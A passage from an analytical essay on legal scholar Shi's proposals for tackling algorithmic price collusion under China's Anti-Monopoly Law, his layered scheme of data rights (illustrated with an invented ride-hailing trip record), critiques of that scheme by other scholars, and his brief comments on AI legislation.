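Other scholars would keep algorithmic collusion under the rules on monopoly agreements and broaden those rules. *Improvement of Theory for Identifying Monopolistic Concerted Practices in Algorithmic Era* proposes that if a firm knows or can foresee relevant information about its competitors, the authority should presume that they exchanged information unless the firm proves otherwise. It would also strengthen firms' duty to distance themselves publicly from collusion. Liu Yilin (2023), in *人工智能时代反垄断法的挑战*,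 also wants a wider definition of concerted practice and would let the authority treat a firm's negligence about what its algorithm does as anti-competitive intent.

This has an advantage over Shi's approach, because the authority would not have to prove dominance and so could act against the five firms with 20% each. But almost any online seller can foresee something about its competitors' prices by looking at their websites, so many innocent firms could have to defend themselves against the proposed presumption.

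A more promising part of the same proposal is to look for human choices in the software's design, especially settings that artificially make prices more transparent or firms' algorithms, data and parameters more alike. For instance, an investigator might find that a firm had set its algorithm to undercut a rival's every discount until the rival gave up, which would be better evidence of the firm's intentions than its market share.

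The two approaches can work together, though scholars disagree about which should come first. Gao Jiancheng (2024), in *算法共谋的反垄断法规制挑战与对策*, would use the rules on agreements where firms have communicated and made a clear agreement, and collective dominance where the authority can prove neither. This is close to Shi's position. *Anti-Monopoly Law Response to Concerted Practices in Oligopoly Markets* (2024) treats the rules on agreements as the main tool for markets with few sellers and collective dominance as a supplement, on the ground that an authority can often prove a concerted practice from indirect evidence. Gao's division seems better for software that acts alone, since indirect evidence of communication is of little use when there was none.

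### The law since 2020

The government first responded in detail in February 2021, when the State Council's anti-monopoly committee issued guidelines for online platforms that used the rules on agreements. As Yang explains, the guidelines recognise that competitors can form a monopoly agreement by collecting sensitive data through a platform, communicating by technical means or using algorithms. Shi was an adviser to the committee that year, but there is no evidence that he influenced the guidelines, which took a different approach from the one his article had proposed.

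The 2022 amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law banned organising other firms to reach a monopoly agreement or giving them substantial help to do so, which could apply to a company that supplies pricing software to competitors. It also added to Article 22, which lists the abuses of dominance, a rule that a dominant firm may not use data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to commit them. This makes clear that using software is no excuse, but the authority must still prove both dominance and abuse.

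The amendment also did not settle the test for joint dominance. Jiao and Song noted that SAMR's 2020 draft had not addressed the subject. *平台经济中纵向共同滥用市场支配地位行为的竞争法规制* (2025) still describes the law as dealing with joint abuse through relatively vague presumptions of market power. Neither change to the statute shows that Shi's proposal became law.

There also seems to be no Chinese decision yet against firms whose algorithms coordinated prices without an agreement. Jiao and Song took their example from India, where a complaint about Uber and Ola's ride-hailing fares had reached the Supreme Court. Without a Chinese case, it is hard to know how an authority would prove joint dominance among users of pricing software, or what it would order them to change.

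SAMR is still studying algorithmic collusion. On 2 December 2026 it announced plans for the five years to 2030, which China News Service (中国新闻网) reported in *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (2026). It will step up research on algorithmic collusion, platforms' demands for the lowest price anywhere online, and "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a small one that might have become a competitor. It also intends to improve the Anti-Monopoly Law further, write or revise guidelines for platforms, and act against platforms that use data and algorithms to commit monopoly offences.

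The announcement included plans to monitor important industries with big data and AI, and to explore tools based on large AI models. Both could help officials notice prices moving together, but officials would still need a legal test for deciding which cases to punish. The announcement did not indicate whether SAMR prefers collective dominance or a wider idea of concerted practice.

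## What rights in data does he propose, and what has he said about AI law?

Shi proposes giving rights in data both to the people and organisations the data describe and to those who collect or process the data, but he would not make either group the owner. He developed this proposal in two articles for Chinese law journals, in 2023 and 2025. He has said much less about AI law, and mostly in general terms.

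### Information, data and the digital form

The 2023 article 数据概念的解构与数据法律制度的构建 appeared in the first issue of that year's *Peking University Law Journal* (中外法学). It breaks down the concept of data as a basis for legislation and discusses what data law should cover as an academic subject.

In *数据分层确权的法理构造*, Shi (2025) distinguishes between information, data and digital form. When one device sends something to another, information is what it sends, data carry the information, and digital code is the form in which they travel. For example, a patient's blood type is information, the entry in the hospital's records is data, and the code used to send that entry to another hospital is the digital form.

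Shi treats data as both a carrier of information and an economic resource, and most of his scheme follows from that. A hospital's record of a patient's blood type, for example, can raise two legal questions. The patient cares about who learns the blood type, while the hospital has paid to collect and store the record and may want to use it for research. Shi also separates data rights, which allocate this resource, from "digital rights", which are human rights as people exercise them in the digital age.

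### Unclear rules and unused data

China's Civil Code mentions data but leaves the protection of data to other laws. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, deal mainly with risk. In December 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy document known as the Data Twenty Articles, which proposed separate rights to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products commercially. A policy document can't create property rights by itself, and this one left the limits of each right vague.

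In his 2025 article in *Global Law Review* (环球法律评论, issue 4), Shi argues that this uncertainty discourages the supply of data. Companies that can't be sure of benefiting from their data hoard it behind "data walls". Individuals have legal defences against misuse but little share in the profits, so they hand over as little data as they can. Government bodies tend to treat their power to manage public data as if it were ownership, and Guangxi's rules of 2019 and 2020 declared that the regional authorities owned government data. Shi thinks that a basic national law should settle who owns data and that state ownership is a constitutional question.

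Trading data is also difficult because a buyer has to check that the seller obtained the data lawfully, processed them properly and faces no claims from anyone else. Several places in China have tried registering data rights, but the registries check only the paperwork, so buyers have little trust in the certificates. The data that reach users are often of poor quality, and developers spend money cleaning them that they could have spent on better algorithms. Small firms may not get the data at all.

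Shi offers little evidence that unclear property rules are the main cause of the obstacles he lists. He writes that complicated contracts make transaction costs grow exponentially, but gives no figures. Some of the obstacles would remain even if rights were clearer. For example, a data set's value depends on what the buyer wants to do with it, so it would be hard to price even if everyone agreed on who held it.

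### Why not ownership?

Shi rejects making anyone the owner of data because ownership developed for things that only one person can use at a time, such as a plot of land where two farmers can't plant different crops. Two companies can analyse copies of the same data without interfering with each other. Copying also makes it hard to identify which object the owner owns or to trace where a copy came from. And an owner normally has full powers to possess, use, profit from and dispose of a thing, which doesn't suit data that several parties control and create value from at the same time.

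He accepts that data resemble property in other ways. They have economic value, whoever runs the servers can control them, and a company can make them scarce by restricting access. He therefore proposes property rights that are limited and less exclusive than ownership. He calls the scheme "layered" because it divides rights by who holds them, what kind of data they cover, what they allow and how strong they are.

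### A trip record in four layers

Suppose a passenger takes a ride-hailing car to a hospital at eight in the morning. The company's app logs the route, and the company enters the trip in a table with thousands of others. From the table it calculates a congestion index for each road, which it sends to the city's traffic centre, and the city publishes the index. (The example is invented.)

The first layer is about who has rights. Shi calls the passenger and the driver content subjects because the record is about them. The ride-hailing company is a conduct subject because it collects, stores and processes the record. The traffic centre also becomes one when it uses the index. Shi bases the claims of conduct subjects on what they spend on equipment, staff, software and legal compliance. One party can have both roles. The company is also a content subject because the table contains information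 about its own business, such as how many trips it sells.

The next layer classifies the data themselves. The Data Twenty Articles divide data into personal, enterprise and public data, but Shi points out that these categories don't share a single criterion. Personal data are defined by whom they are about, enterprise data by whether a company produces or lawfully obtains them, and public data by a mix of the two approaches. The trip record is therefore both personal and enterprise data, and the labels don't show whose interest comes first.

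Shi would classify every record in two ways. The first is by whom the data are about (individuals, companies or the public). The second is by who controls or processes the data and what state they are in. He lists five states, and the data in the example pass through all of them: raw (the app's log), structured (the table), derived (the index), transmitted (the feed to the traffic centre) and open (the published index). Regulators would also grade the data by whom a leak could harm and how badly. A record of a trip to a hospital may reveal an illness, so it probably deserves more protection than a record of a trip to a railway station.

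The third layer contains the rights that conduct subjects can have:

- The right to hold data lets the company keep them under its control and stop others from stealing, altering, leaking or destroying them.
- The right to use them lets it analyse the trips for its own purposes and make derived data such as the index.
- The right to operate them commercially lets it sell or license data to others, or use them as security for a loan.

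These are the three rights of the Data Twenty Articles, with a correction. That document attached each right to a different thing, and only "data products" came with a right of commercial operation, so Shi asks what the legal basis for selling data would be. China's National Data Administration has since redefined the three rights so that they all apply to "data", but he objects that its definitions still don't make clear who holds each right, and that they favour processors over the people the data describe.

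A company can gain these rights through consent or a contract, through a specific law, or through its own work on the data. Under Shi's proposal, a company can hold data only if it came from a lawful source, so presumably it couldn't gain rights in stolen records by reworking them. It is unclear how much work is enough to create a right.

In the last layer, the strength of each right depends on the state of the data, as the table shows. "Masked" data is data from which the company has removed or disguised sensitive details.

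| State of the data | Holding | Use | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw (the log) | Not exclusive; passengers may authorise other companies too | Only as authorised or for the original purpose | No trade in personal information, trade secrets or data affecting national security; limited circulation once masked |
| Structured (the table) | Exclusive for the company's own version, but passengers may still authorise others to have the raw data | As for raw data | As for raw data |
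| Derived (the index) | Exclusive, but the company may not trace the index back to the raw data | Free once masked, within the law | Free once masked, within the law |
| Transmitted (the feed) | Depends on the kind of data sent | Same, plus the terms of the transfer agreement | Same, plus the terms of the transfer agreement |
| Open (the published index) | Free, for holders who meet set conditions | Free for the stated purposes | Free for the stated purposes |

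The company could therefore license the congestion index to a delivery firm but couldn't sell the firm passengers' trip histories. A passenger could also share the record of the same trip with a rival app.

Shi's scheme doesn't make clear whether the company may use the table to build a traffic index for sale. The company may use the table only as authorised or for the purpose for which it collected the data, and the passenger shared a location so that a driver could find the way. Shi includes making derived data in the right of use, but doesn't explain how this fits with the limit on purpose. In practice, the answer might depend on the app's privacy policy.

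Masking can also fail when an index draws on too few trips. Suppose the index is a road's normal speed divided by its current speed. If cars usually travel at 45 km/h and 200 of them now average 18 km/h, the index is 2.5 and reveals nothing about any one passenger. But if only one car uses a side road at three in the morning, that road's index describes a single trip. Shi's ban on tracing derived data back to their source is aimed at this sort of risk, though he gives no test for how much risk is acceptable.

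Shi's rules for open data also contradict his own definition. He defines open data as data that anyone may freely obtain, use and share, but then requires holders to meet conditions and users to keep to stated purposes.

### The dispute over data property

Many Chinese scholars think the law should not create property rights in data. Shi lists six of their objections. Mei Xiaying, of the University of International Business and Economics, argues that the characteristics of data make it a poor object for rights. Zhou Hanhua holds that China already protects data well enough, so new rights would serve no practical purpose. Others say property rights would obstruct the circulation of data, conflict with how the digital economy works, or privatise a public good.

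The remaining objection comes from Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University, who doubts that property rights would settle disputes over the use of data. Ding (2023), in *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构*, starts from the complaint that a few companies control most of the data while individuals and small merchants struggle to use them. Several parties have interests in the same data, and the data's value depends on combining them and on the setting. Ding would therefore regulate how companies behave without deciding who owns the data. Merchants on a platform would get limited access to its publicly available data, and individuals could take their personal information elsewhere.

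Much of the argument concerns the "tragedy of the commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin's account of how people ruin a shared resource. Each herder on an open pasture profits from adding another animal, but all the herders share the damage to the grass, so they add too many. Dividing the pasture into private plots is one solution, because each owner then bears the damage from overgrazing. Ding replied in another article that Hardin's account doesn't apply to data, because repeated use doesn't wear data out. Zhou objected that data were never an empty commons, because people already have interests in them.

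Shi agrees that use doesn't exhaust data as a resource and may make them more valuable. But he thinks this argument leaves out their other role as carriers of information. Companies that collect, misuse and sell data unlawfully can damage privacy, trade secrets and national security even though the data remain intact. Many firms could copy the record of the hospital trip without degrading it, but each copy would leave the passenger worse off. Shi replies to Zhou that people with interests in data can't defend those interests effectively without clear rights.

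This reply makes a good case for the passenger's rights but a much weaker one for the ride-hailing company's. The harm Shi describes falls on content subjects, and giving the company property rights in its table does nothing to prevent it. Ding could accept everything Shi says about overexploitation and still propose stricter rules on conduct to address it. Shi's case for the company's rights therefore has to rest on his other argument, that firms won't invest in good data or sell them unless the law protects their investment. He hasn't really tested this claim about how businesses behave. China's platforms collected enormous amounts of data without such rights, though they might have shared more if they had been surer of their legal position.

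Shi agrees with his critics that absolute, exclusive rights would entrench the companies that already have the most data. He and Ding also both want people to be able to pass data about themselves to another company.

### Are his exclusive rights consistent?

Shi argues for weaker exclusivity, but he would also give companies exclusive holding rights over structured and derived data. These positions are compatible up to a point, because the exclusivity covers only the company's own version of the data. A rival may not copy the congestion index, but it may record its own trips and calculate another one. Copyright similarly protects a guidebook without stopping anyone from visiting the same town and writing a different one.

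But Shi's reasons against ownership of the log also apply to the index. Any number of delivery firms could use the index at once without wearing it out, and copying it costs almost nothing, so if excluding people from raw data is wasteful, excluding them from derived data is too. The only difference is that somebody did the work of producing the index. Exclusive rights can be defended as an incentive to do that work, as patents are, but patents expire, and Shi sets no time limit on exclusive rights in data.

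The freedom to make a competing index may also be of little use in practice. If one company carries nearly all of a city's ride-hailing passengers, a newcomer can't record enough trips to measure congestion. Passengers could authorise the newcomer to have their records, but thousands of them would need to do so. If too few did, the company could keep both its table and its index to itself, which looks much like the data wall that Shi wanted to remove.

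He does allow for some access in the public interest. He cites the European Union's Data Act, which requires companies to give data to public bodies in certain circumstances, so a Chinese city might obtain the index on similar grounds. A competitor would need another route, such as a claim that the company was abusing a dominant position. Surprisingly for a competition lawyer, he didn't build that route into the scheme, or at least limit the exclusive rights of firms whose data nobody else can realistically collect.

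### AI law

Shi's known statements on AI law come from two newspaper articles in the last week of 2025. On 24 December he called in *Legal Daily* for China to move ahead with legislation promoting the healthy development of AI, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). The MLex article still described him as a vice president of CUPL. The phrase "healthy development" is common in Chinese policy and does not specify how strict the rules should be.

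A week later, on 31 December, Shi (2025) briefly mentioned AI in a *China Daily* article, *A predictable regulatory framework is the key to progress*. He groups it with platforms and data governance as a new field in which China legislates incrementally and supervises in an "inclusive, prudential" way. He explains that the aim is to avoid both disorder from gaps in the rules and sudden policy changes that could stifle innovation. He is describing and praising government policy here, and says little about what he would change.

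It is also hard to reconcile with his work on data. He wrote in *China Daily* that businesses in China "no longer need to divert resources to navigate policy uncertainties". Earlier the same year, he had complained in *Global Law Review* that companies were spending money on dealing with such uncertainty because nobody knew what rights they had in data. The journal article is the better guide to his views, since it makes a detailed argument to other lawyers, while the newspaper piece presents China's legal system to foreign readers.

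Mei (2025), one of the critics of data property, is more cautious than Shi about legislating on AI. In *人工智能立法的基本问题*, Mei argues that the time is not yet fully ripe for a single AI law, partly because such a law would need its own subject and methods and lawmakers haven't finished rethinking their approach. This need not conflict with Shi's position, because legislating in increments could mean several narrower laws. The government has since moved in the direction Shi wanted. By June 2026 China had committed to more research on AI legislation and to advancing the drafting, according to *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀).

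Shi seems to have made no published statements on generative AI, training data or the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. The symposium he hosted in October 2026 covered AI liability and agents, but its programme isn't evidence of his opinions. His data scheme would still affect AI developers if China adopted it. Companies could use raw and structured data only as authorised or for the original purpose, so a firm that had collected customers' messages to run a chat service might need new permission before training a model on them.
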